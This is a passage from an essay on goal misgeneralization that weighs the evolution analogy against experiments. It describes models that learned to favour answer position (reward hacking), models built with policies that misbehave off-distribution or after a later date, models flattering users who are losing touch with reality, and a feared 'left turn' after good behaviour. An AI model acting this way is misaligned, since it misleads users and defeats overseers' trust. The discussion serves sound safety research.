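*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that if two substantially different goals fit the training environment equally well, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The result doesn't give a probability for this outcome.

Researchers have reproduced the CoinRun failure in a language model. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every example was factually and logically correct, but the model learned to favour a position instead of the right answer. Its behaviour also changed on kinds of question it had never trained on.

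Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models that would fail in ways the researchers chose. They first trained a model on transcripts that mixed several policies, each with its own behaviour for each kind of task. They then used reinforcement learning on some of those tasks, which strengthened whichever policy earned the most reward there. For example, reinforcement learning would favour a policy that scores 90% on the training tasks and behaves badly on all others over one that scores 85% and behaves well everywhere.

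One of their demonstrations involves tasks that training did not cover, and another a change in time. The second resembles Goodman's "grue", since two policies may differ only after some later date.

In both studies, the researchers arranged for the failure to happen, so neither study shows how often ordinary training gives a language model the wrong goal. Both are counterexamples, like evolution, but they are much easier to inspect.

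Flattery might be a natural example. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, note that "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" fit the training data equally well. They think that models have mostly learned the second, and have sometimes flattered users who were losing touch with reality. The essay on selective breeding accepts that this happens but attributes it to the training objective, because companies also want people to enjoy using their models. If training rewarded users' approval, a model that seeks approval has learned what it was trained to do. The CoinRun agent differs because its reward was correct.

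The same essay gives the encouraging example of developers training models to respond gently to distressed users and guide them back towards reality. According to the essay, this often works, but making the behaviour reliable in every situation is harder, and developers have needed a growing list of techniques to do it.

### What evolution still adds

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist gives a common defence of the comparison, which is that human evolution is our only example of an optimisation process that produced a general intelligence. Reid could have defended his argument from the Earth in the same way, but that would not have made Jupiter any more likely to have inhabitants. The defence has also weakened now that language models can do such a wide range of things.

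A good source case should also yield correct predictions. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* includes a reply that lists parallels between evolution and neural networks. For example, attackers usually beat defenders when people try to fool a network, and arms races are also common in nature. These parallels are interesting, but someone who already knows how networks behave can find them quite easily. Predicting a result before the experiment would be more impressive.

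As a counterexample, evolution now adds little to CoinRun, where the reward is undisputed and anyone can move the coin and run the game again. But the agent in CoinRun couldn't have understood what its trainers wanted, whereas people do understand what natural selection favoured, and most of them still don't care about it. The human case is therefore a better reason to distrust an AI that can explain its developers' intentions perfectly. Even so, it only shows that understanding a goal doesn't guarantee pursuing it. Developers can both explain a goal to an AI and train the AI on it, which natural selection had no way to do before people had the concept of fitness.

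Evolution is also the only one of these cases in which the learner became capable enough to remake its surroundings. Experiments on weaker systems can't show the effect of that ability, just as the sales of 1987 couldn't show the effect of the date. We can't isolate the effect in human history either, because so much else changed at the same time. The human case is a reason to train models of increasing ability in the same way and check whether their goals persist, but it can't replace the results of those experiments.

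Soares doubts that such results would settle the matter in time. He says he won't be reassured by models that answer moral questions well, since he expects good behaviour right up to the left turn. He might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, but he hopes to recognise them when he sees them. Naming them beforehand would be more useful.
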